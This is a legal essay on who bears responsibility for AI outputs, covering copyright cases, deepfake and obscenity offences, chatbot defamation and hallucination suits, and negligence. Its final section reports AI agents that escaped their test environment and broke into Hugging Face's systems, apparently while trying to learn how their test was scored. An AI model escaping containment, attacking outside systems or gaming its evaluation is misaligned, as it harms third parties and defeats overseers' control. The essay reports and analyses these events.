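Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that users were responsible for the watermarks in her judgment of 4 November 2025. A user's prompt influences what a picture shows, but the user doesn't control whether a watermark appears across it. The watermarks appeared because Stability had trained the model on watermarked photographs, and Stability, unlike its users, could have filtered these out.

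Smith called her findings in Getty's favour "historic and extremely limited in scope". They covered particular examples of iStock marks from the first series of the model, where people had used it through Stability's own online services, and of a Getty Images mark from version 2.1. Getty had no evidence that any user in Britain had received a watermark in ordinary use of later versions. Smith also rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of its marks, and she could not tell how many watermarked pictures people had made.

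Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes this as liability that providers cannot shift to users, which goes too far because Smith's reasoning is strongest for a feature that users neither requested nor wanted. Someone who asks for a shoe with a famous sports logo has chosen to include the logo, and a provider could fairly say that this user had control over the mark.

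The court didn't decide who makes the copy when an output reproduces a photograph. Getty dropped that claim, apparently because Stability's technical measures had already given it what it wanted, according to the Singapore Academy of Law. Getty's appeal won't settle the question either. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 and concerns Getty's remaining copyright claim, that the model itself is an infringing copy.

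### Ultraman in Guangzhou and Hangzhou

Chinese courts reached the question earlier and spent less time on who triggers the output. Both leading cases are about Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese television series, and the company that holds the Chinese licence brought both.

The defendant in the first case ran a website that offered AI drawing as part of a paid membership, using another company's model rather than training its own. When the Ultraman licensee asked for the character, the site returned pictures that closely resembled it. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the site had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work, though the user had named the character and another company's model had drawn it.

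Under Chinese law a court can order an infringer to stop even if the infringer was not at fault, but it normally awards damages only if there was fault. The judges found the site at fault because it had neglected its duties to give copyright owners a way to complain, warn users against infringing other people's rights, and label its pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars) of the 300,000 that the licensee had asked for. It also ordered the site to filter prompts well enough that users' normal requests would no longer produce Ultraman, but did not require it to block every possible workaround.

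Labelling is an odd item on that list, because a label identifying a picture as AI-made is useful to viewers but doesn't make the picture any less infringing. The complaint channel and the warning are more clearly connected to preventing copies.

In the Hangzhou case, the users had done much more of the work. They uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained LoRAs (small add-on models) on them and shared the results. Other users then generated new pictures of Ultraman with the shared LoRAs. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had not directly infringed, since its users had supplied the pictures and trained the LoRAs, but that it was liable for helping them infringe. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision on 30 December 2024, with an award of 30,000 yuan.

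The platform had not known about each upload, but the judges decided that it should have noticed, because Ultraman is famous, the add-ons were easy to find on the site and the platform made money from the service. They treated the duty of care as depending on the kind of service a platform runs, how obvious the infringement is, how the platform earns its money and what it could reasonably do to prevent harm.

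Under *Cox*, the contributory claim would probably fail on the same facts, because "should have known" is a much weaker standard than intent to infringe. The licensee would need to show that the platform had promoted the Ultraman add-ons for copying, or rely on vicarious liability.

### What a more specific prompt changes

The Singapore Academy of Law suggests that the user would be liable instead of the developer if only complex or numerous prompts could produce the infringing output. It places *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025) at the opposite extreme. In that case, a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for reproducing song lyrics because prompts as simple as a request for the words of a named song had produced them.

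This is a sensible starting point, but it combines specific prompts with insistent ones, and these matter for different reasons.

A specific prompt shifts responsibility for making the copy to the user only if the user supplies some of the protected expression. One way to test this would be to give the same prompt to a model that was not trained on the work. If a user uploads a page from the book, or describes the fox in such detail that this other model would draw it too, the user has supplied the expression and the provider resembles the photocopier shop. Naming the character fails this test, because a model that was not trained on Ultraman could not draw him from the name alone.

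Naming a character still makes the user's position worse, because it helps to prove copying and makes it hard to claim ignorance. In the United States, a court can award up to 150,000 dollars per work for wilful infringement, five times the usual maximum. But the user's naming the character does little to protect the provider. Requests for famous characters by name are easy to predict and block, which is why the Guangzhou judges expected a filter.

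A provider has a stronger case when the user had to persist to get the copy. Suppose a user has to rephrase a request 500 times to get round a filter. If liability depends on fault, the provider has a good defence, because it took precautions and the user set out to defeat them. Under strict liability, precautions are no defence, so the provider would have to argue that the user caused the copy, which is plausible, although the model still supplied the character.

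A user who asks for Darth Vader and a provider that delivers him can both infringe, and blaming one doesn't necessarily reduce the other's blame. American courts can obscure this in volition cases when they ask who made "the" copy, as if only one party could have made it. The risk for copyright owners is that a court applies the photocopier comparison to a named character and then finds no contributory liability under *Cox*. Owners would be left with vicarious liability and claims against a very large number of individual users, most of whom are not worth suing.

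### The fox from the children's book

In version (a) of the poster, the designer typed one short prompt for a fox in a red coat and used the first result. Printing it would probably infringe copyright in the United States and Britain if the fox took enough of the character's form. This holds even if the designer had never opened the book, because the model may have been trained on it.

The provider is also most exposed in version (a), because the designer asked for nothing that belongs to the book. If the fox wore the publisher's badge on its coat, Smith's reasoning about the watermark would apply almost exactly, though a designer who sold the posters might be using the badge in trade too. In China, the provider could avoid damages more easily than the Ultraman site did. Ultraman is famous, but a fox from a little-known picture book may not be on any list of blocked terms until its owner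 complains. A provider that had a complaint channel, warned its users and acted promptly might only have to stop generating the fox.

In version (b), with the 200 revisions, the answer depends on the direction of the changes. If the designer kept adjusting the muzzle and the coat until they matched the book, the designer chose the resemblance, and the logs will show it. A Chinese court would want to see the same logs before recognising the designer as an author, so a designer who deletes them to hide the copying also loses the best proof of authorship.

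In version (c), the designer picks one of 200 images made from a single prompt and leaves the rest unused. If only one of the 200 looks like the character and the designer knows the book, picking that image is a decision to use the copy. A designer who doesn't know the book picks it innocently, but that is no defence.

Version (d), the planned poster, separates the user's responsibility from the provider's most clearly. If the designer's plan specifies only that the fox stands on the left and looks back over its shoulder, and the model fills in the character from the book, the provider is nearly as exposed to liability as in version (a). But if the designer traced the book's fox and gave the model the tracing as a starting image, the designer supplied the protected expression, and the provider has its strongest argument that it only provided a machine, like the owner of a photocopier.

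## Unlawful images and chats: when asking counts as making

The designer who traces the fox from the children's book is to blame for the copy because the tracing supplied the protected expression. When the law forbids a kind of image altogether, it matters much less who supplied the expression, so a person can commit a crime by writing a prompt too short to earn them any copyright.

### The British offences

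Creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without that person's consent has been a crime in England and Wales since 6 February 2026. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines this as an image that looks like a photograph or film of the person but is not simply one, and that appears to show an adult in an intimate state. Other laws cover sexual images of children, including artificial ones.

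Parliament passed the section in the summer of 2025, but the government brought it into force only after a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that was producing sexualised pictures of real people. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, says the controversy prompted the move. The justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the commencement regulations on 15 January, according to her letter *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026).

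The prosecution has to prove three things:

1. The defendant intentionally created a purported intimate image of another person.
2. That person did not consent to its creation.
3. The defendant did not reasonably believe that they consented. A court considers all the circumstances, including anything the defendant did to find out.

The offence requires the defendant to intend to create the image, but the standard for consent is closer to carelessness, so someone who sincerely but unreasonably believed that the person would not mind is still guilty. Someone who asks a model for an invented woman in ordinary clothes, and gets a nude that happens to resemble a stranger, has not intentionally created an intimate image of that stranger. Defendants also have a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, which the Act does not define. The maximum penalty is currently six months in prison, a fine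 or both.

Liability under the Act does not depend on who chose the picture's lighting or composition. Someone who alters an existing intimate photograph commits this offence only if the new version shows something intimate that the original did not, or adds another person. Changing the background or the light is not enough, although such choices could give an editor some copyright.

A second offence covers requesting such an image "in general or specific terms". The person who asks is guilty even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the person they asked is. It is also an offence to ask that the image, if made, include or leave out something in particular. In American copyright law, a request in general terms conveys only an idea and gives the requester no copyright.

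Someone who prompts a model seems to fall under the first offence, as the creator of the image, even though a prompt looks like a request. The second offence concerns requests addressed to a "person or persons", or made available for people to see, and a model is not a person. The Beijing Internet Court reasoned similarly in *Li v. Liu* when it held that a model has no will of its own and looked to the person using it as the creator.

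A person who privately types the request into a model and is refused has apparently committed neither offence. The first requires an image, and English law punishes attempts only at offences that can go before a jury, which this one can't. If the person sends the same words to a freelance artist, they have committed the second offence before the artist replies. A refused request in a public post is harder to classify, because people can read it even though it is addressed to a chatbot.

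### Producing and possessing in the United States

American prosecutors also treat the person who prompts as the maker. In *United States v. Anderegg*, they charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with knowingly producing obscene images of children using Stable Diffusion, and with distributing the images, sending them to a minor and possessing them. The government conceded that the images do not depict any actual child, according to the opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, which appears in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). But the federal statute does not require that the child exist, and it expressly covers computer-generated pictures.

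The U.S. Copyright Office would probably say that Stable Diffusion, not Anderegg, determined the expressive elements of those pictures. This needn't conflict with the charge, which concerns only whether he knowingly brought about pictures of a forbidden kind. A person can do that without deciding their particular lines and colours.

Anderegg asked the trial judge to dismiss the charges. The judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal, relying on three Supreme Court decisions:

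- ***Stanley v. Georgia* (1969)** held that the state cannot punish people merely for possessing obscene material in their own homes.
- ***Osborne v. Ohio* (1990)** allowed states to ban the possession of sexual images of actual children, even at home, because making and circulating them harms those children.
- ***Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002)** refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child.

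The government argued that artificial images help abusers groom children and may normalise abuse and sustain a market for real images. It also argued that investigators increasingly cannot tell artificial images from real ones. The judges had misgivings, particularly about the last point, but held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could overturn that decision. Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for new guidance in an appropriate case.

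The appeal did not concern the production charge, so the court did not decide whether prompting counts as producing. That charge still stands, and Anderegg may face trial for making images that he had a constitutional right to keep at home. With a film camera and a laboratory, making and keeping a picture are separate steps, but a model on a home computer saves the picture as it makes it. A defence lawyer could argue that the right to possess such material means little if producing it privately is a crime. The government could answer that the Supreme Court has always read *Stanley* narrowly, and that it refused in 1973 to protect people who import obscene films for private use.

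The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered photographs of real children affect those children's interests and are closer to the images it had already allowed states to ban.

### Grok and its users

The Grok scandal involved altered photographs of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has an account on his social network X. In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using the account to create and share sexualised pictures of real people, including children.

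Users and the company both contributed to these pictures. A user chose the victim and asked for the change, and the model generated what the photograph did not show. The company decided which requests the tool would accept and let it work inside a social network, where a picture could spread immediately.

X focused on the user's contribution. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports X's statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, just like people who upload it. In July, Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that xAI had since sued a man who used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children.

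The statement is right but incomplete. Many of these users probably knew exactly what they were asking for, but blaming them does not excuse the company, whose own response showed how much it could control. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It also announced that it would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, and later restricted the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. This restriction may make users easier to identify, but it does not by itself stop a subscriber from making such an image.

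### What regulators and claimants did about the provider

In Britain, the online safety regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Those duties apply whoever made the content, so Ofcom does not have to decide whether Grok or the user made it.

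The same Act gives Ofcom much less power over the tool itself. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that an image a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it was considering whether to investigate that service's age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation the same day into how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

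By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties about illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age gates, a problem that X then fixed and that was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom had not found that X broke the law and had not fined it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

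On 2 January, ten days before Ofcom opened its case, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave X 72 hours to report what the company had done about Grok. It warned that X could lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection platforms have from liability for what their users post. X responded by blocking posts and deleting accounts.

On 10 February the Indian government amended its Information Technology Rules, with effect from 20 February. The amended rules define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered to appear real. A service that lets people make such material must take reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful kinds, including intimate images made without consent, and must label what it allows. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court or government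 order. For a company like xAI, the duty to prevent matters more than the deadline, because that duty applies before any picture exists.

A group of women has filed a proposed class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes of them that Grok generated. A federal judge in California let them sue under pseudonyms after finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The court also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

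Minnesota has gone further and banned the tools. Since 1 August 2026, companies whose apps or websites let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent have faced fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, and the Trump administration supported the lawsuit. Some free-speech groups also thought parts of the law went too far.

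In early September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes his order, in which he cited the state's view that it is too late to act against users once the pictures are already spreading. Frank also cited a study of an AI editing tool on a social media site, which the order as quoted does not name, though the description fits X. In its first 11 days, the tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, roughly 190 a minute, including around 23,000 of children. Police and courts could not pursue users at that rate. But Frank has yet to rule on the First Amendment question, and could still strike down the ban.

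### The developers of Alien Chat

A Chinese court has treated a chatbot's developers as the makers of what it wrote. Alien Chat launched in 2023 and offered paying users an "emotional companionship" chatbot based on an overseas language model. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one of its two developers to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

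The court examined a random sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 (29%), according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and earned more than 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 US dollars) in membership fees, ComplexDiscovery reports.

The standing instructions that the developers gave the model shaped every conversation on the app, and these counted against them. According to OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), the court found that the developers had deliberately changed these instructions to generate obscene content and make money from it. Users wrote their half of each chat and another company's model generated the replies, and the developers could not have predicted any particular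 sentence.

The 29% figure is ambiguous evidence for that conclusion because it shows that obscene chats were common, but not whether the developers' instructions, the users' requests or the underlying model contributed most. A fair test would be to run the same user messages through the overseas model without the added instructions. If the replies were just as obscene, the instructions would have made little difference, although the developers might still be guilty of knowingly selling the result.

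The developers appealed. In January 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing to get expert opinions on technical questions, according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December, so the sentences are not final.

Two months after the convictions, another Shanghai district court held that six sets of Midjourney prompts were only ideas and were not protected by copyright. The decisions are compatible. The prompts did not fix the form of any picture, just as the chatbot's instructions did not fix the wording of any reply, but the criminal court needed to find only that the instructions were meant to produce a certain kind of reply and did so.

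### Why intention is enough

Copyright gives someone exclusive rights in one particular picture, so a court has to connect that picture's features to that person. Each of these offences instead covers a whole category of pictures or texts, and any item in that category is enough for the offence.

Suppose a prompt narrows a model's possible outputs to 64 images, all of them unlawful. The seed determines which one appears, but the user has broken the law whichever it is, just as people who pay for an arson are responsible for the fire even if they leave the time and method to somebody else. If the 64 images were harmless pictures of foxes, the seed would have determined most of what a copyright claimant wants to own.

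The user also decides much of what makes the output harmful. A sexual deepfake harms its victim because it appears to show them, and the user chose that person. Details left to the model, such as the lighting, make little difference to the victim.

If the designer in the poster example were making an unlawful image instead, the four methods would lead to much the same result. A single prompt would be enough to make the designer responsible. In version (c), where the designer picks one of 200 images, the designer would also be responsible for the 199 rejected ones, having intended to create images of that kind. A plan would matter mainly as evidence of what the designer wanted.

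Repetition can therefore help a prosecutor much more than it helps an artist. Suppose only 2 of the 64 possible images are unlawful. Someone who runs the prompt once and gets one of them may well have done so by accident. Someone who knows the odds and runs it 100 times, hoping for an unlawful image, has about a 96% chance of getting at least one. Rerunning a prompt this way, which the U.S. Copyright Office calls re-rolling the dice, doesn't make the user an author, but it is strong evidence of intention. A prosecutor would want the same prompt logs that a copyright claimant should keep.

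Intention works less well as a test of responsibility for providers. xAI did not choose the people in the photographs, and probably had no particular picture in mind. But a provider can know that its service is producing unlawful images at a certain rate, and be able to reduce it. The Online Safety Act, the Indian rules and the Minnesota ban rely on that ability to prevent harm, not on an intention to cause any one image. The Alien Chat developers were easier to convict because the court found that they wanted the obscene chats, which were part of what they were selling.

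## Harm that nobody asked for

Courts can't use intention to decide who is responsible when a chatbot accuses a real person of a crime it made up, or when AI agents break into another company's computers, because neither the user nor the provider wanted this. They usually ask instead whether somebody was careless, which depends on what that person could have foreseen and done to prevent the harm.

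### The crime that ChatGPT invented

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and couldn't retrieve documents, but Riehl kept asking, and it eventually produced a summary. In this version, the lawsuit accused Walters, whom ChatGPT described as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement.

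Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which means communicating to someone else a false statement that damages a person's reputation. In May 2025, Georgia state court judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes her three grounds as independent, so Walters would have had to overcome all of them.

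Cason held that the summary did not communicate facts. She asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, which was before the lawsuit began. He also had his own copy of the complaint.

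Cason also found no evidence of carelessness. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise a company running a language model would be strictly liable for all its errors, however hard it had tried to avoid them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not challenge this.

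As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. This is very hard to show when a model writes the statement, because no employee knows it exists.

Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

### How much a warning should excuse

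Eric Goldman, an American law professor, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he points out that if OpenAI's general warnings were enough by themselves, nobody could win such a case. The ruling can be read more narrowly, since Cason also relied on Riehl's doubts and on the replies that contradicted the summary. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a prospective employee, and had no documents to check the answer against, could reasonably take it more seriously than Riehl did. If they forwarded the answer to a colleague, the colleague probably wouldn't see the warnings.

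According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested that its outputs can never really be statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". This confuses how a sentence is produced with what it means. Someone who reads that Walters stole money doesn't care whether the software drew the words at random.

Cason's answer on negligence is stronger, but her comparison with other publishers is imperfect. Newspaper editors know that some stories will be wrong, but they can check each one. Nobody at OpenAI reads a ChatGPT answer before the user does, so OpenAI can take care only in how it builds and tests the system. A claimant therefore needs evidence that OpenAI failed to take a precaution that a careful company would have taken. Goldman notes that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard that courts would hold it to.

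Other claimants have tried to supply what was missing from Walters's case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, saying it had lost customers because Google's AI-written search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. If the company can prove this, it will have shown a loss, which Walters did not.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot that falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. He said the statements had continued after he complained. They settled that August, so no court ruled on the claim. In October 2025 he sued Google over other invented accusations. That suit had not reached trial by the end of the year.

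A complaint matters because it tells the provider which person the model has defamed and with what falsehood, so the provider can try to block such output. Before the complaint, the provider can foresee only that the model will sometimes defame somebody.

### Section 230 and the authorship question

AI companies might seem to have a simpler defence in Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. A social network is therefore normally not liable for carrying a defamatory post, though the person who wrote it is. None of Cason's three grounds involved Section 230.

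Section 230 doesn't protect a service's own content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A court applying it to a chatbot would therefore have to decide who created the answer, which is close to the question the U.S. Copyright Office asks about prompts.

The leading case on partial responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website for finding roommates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. A federal appeals court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. It held that the site had helped to develop this allegedly discriminatory content, but was not responsible for what users typed into a blank box for extra comments.

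By that test, OpenAI would struggle to rely on Section 230 against a plaintiff like Walters. Riehl supplied a link and a request for a summary, and the accusation came from the model. If he had pasted in a libellous letter and asked for a translation, he would have supplied the accusation, and OpenAI's defence would be much stronger.

The closest precedent in the companies' favour is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Google's search results had joined fragments of two neighbouring entries in a legal publication, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. Some defenders of AI companies similarly argue that a chatbot only recombines what other people wrote. But Google had displayed words already on somebody else's page, whereas ChatGPT wrote a new, false sentence. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme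 Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated material, though his remark isn't binding.

Like the test for authorship, this test separates what the user put in from what the system added. A provider could argue that authorship of its outputs belongs to its users in order to avoid liability. The Copyright Office's view that the model determines the expression weighs against that argument.

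Unlike copyright, which can leave a picture without an author, Section 230 allows several people to be responsible for one text. An AI company loses the statute's protection if it contributed even part of what was unlawful. Losing it does not make the company liable, because the claimant still has to prove everything that Walters failed to prove.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university. According to 浙江法治报's newspaper report *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the chatbot gave inaccurate information about a campus and kept saying the campus existed after Liang objected. It also promised him 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars) if it was wrong. When he pasted in details from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

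The court ruled against him in December 2025. It gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

1. A model is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger.
2. The company had not used the model to set or communicate terms of its own.
3. Ordinary social expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.
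4. The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

These reasons are convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, but they would not excuse every business that uses a chatbot. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misleading claims made by the chatbot on its website, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this with a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision ordering Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Both chatbots were answering customers' questions about the business that used them, whereas Liang's answered questions on any subject, and nobody would expect the company to guarantee its answer about where a university is.

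Liang also claimed that the false information had injured him. The court applied ordinary fault liability to this claim rather than strict liability for defective products. It classified the chatbot as a service, with no specific purpose and no workable quality standard for inspecting it. It added that the content of an answer is not usually highly dangerous, that providers can't adequately foresee or control what their models generate, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

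Unpredictability therefore protected the provider from strict liability, but it didn't end the inquiry, because a company that can't predict individual answers can still take precautions against bad ones. The court described three duties:

- **Illegal content.** The provider has a strict duty to screen out material that the law prohibits.
- **Warnings.** It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning at the right moment when a question affects someone's safety or other major interests.
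- **Reliability.** It must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate.

The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the model had completed the required government filing and security assessment. The court found that the company had taken enough care. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court found that the mistake had not affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

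Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the newspaper that, as he reads the judgment, a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited material, whatever precautions it took, but only has to make reasonable efforts to be accurate. The best justification for treating the two differently, even though the same unpredictable model produces both, is that software can often recognise prohibited material from the text or picture alone, while an invented campus looks like a real one until somebody checks.

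The court expected more from services in fields such as healthcare and emotional companionship. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons note that the case leaves open what precautions a provider owes to children or mentally vulnerable users if a false answer leads to real harm. American courts may reach that question sooner. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

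### Foreseeable uses in English law

English courts have decided very few cases on harm caused by AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement of how it thinks existing law applies. Lavy, Munden and colleagues limit the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, to harm that nobody caused deliberately. It doesn't bind judges, but they are likely to consider it.

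If the companies involved have a contract with each other, it will usually settle who is liable. Otherwise the main legal claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and foreseeable harm as a result. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who advised the drafters, summarises their conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a tool with one narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee.

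Suppose a company sells software for reading chest X-rays, and the software misses an obvious tumour. The company knew what doctors would use it for and could have tested it on thousands of X-rays. If a doctor uploads the same X-ray to a general chatbot and it also misses the tumour, the chatbot's provider might reasonably say that it never offered the chatbot for that purpose. This argument gets weaker as such uses become common, because a provider that knows many people upload X-rays can no longer call that use unforeseeable.

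According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A user who makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to be careless. Users can still share the blame. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the statement's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce that person's damages.

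For defamation, the taskforce suggests asking who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Companies are more likely to meet this test if they review the output before publication, or if they deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public as part of their business. For example, if an advertising firm's AI agent runs a campaign and posts a false claim that a rival's coats contain real fox fur, the firm is probably a publisher, even though no employee chose the words.

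If an employee had read and approved the post, the firm's role as publisher would be even clearer. That could discourage firms from checking posts, but a firm gains little by not checking. Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The public interest defence, for example, requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest, which is hard to hold about a post nobody has read.

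Strict liability does little to help the rival or most other people harmed by software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but the taskforce thinks that pure software is unlikely to count as goods. A producer could therefore be strictly liable for a faulty model in a robot but not for the same model on a website. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, intends to review this.

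The Law Commission is less confident than the taskforce that existing law is sufficient. Its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2025) warned that when a system acts autonomously and nobody can explain its output, there may be harms for which no person is liable. The paper mentioned legal personality for some AI systems as a radical option but did not propose it. An AI system that could be sued could not pay compensation unless the law also gave it money or insurance. The taskforce instead expects judges to adapt the rules on causation. If several parties were careless and nobody can show that the harm depended on any one of them, it may be enough for liability that each contributed materially to it.

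In its *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also preferred to rely on existing law. It recommended liability that varies with a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took proper care. It also questioned whether India's "safe harbour" for online platforms covers systems that generate content themselves, which is much like the question about Section 230.

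### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can cause harm by acting as well as by producing false text. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, the company whose image-generation software appeared earlier. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Nobody had told the agents to break into anything, and the independent evaluator METR found in an August report that they mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

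California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and bases this on four main allegations:

- OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks, and that they behaved unpredictably.
- It deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models that it builds into its public ones.
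- It tested them in an environment that they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped.
- It found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Smalley quotes a statement in which OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said that California had singled it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, an argument like the one that worked against Walters. But if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

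OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, because they gave Riehl a reason to check the answer. California, however, uses OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back almost a decade, to show that the company understood the danger. Hugging Face was not using the agents, so a warning to users could not have protected it.

OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted which company its agents would attack, or how, but English negligence law, at least, does not require that much foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp in, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though an explosion was not. By the same reasoning, it would be enough that OpenAI could foresee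 some kind of break-in. Unpredictable details matter much less in negligence than in copyright.

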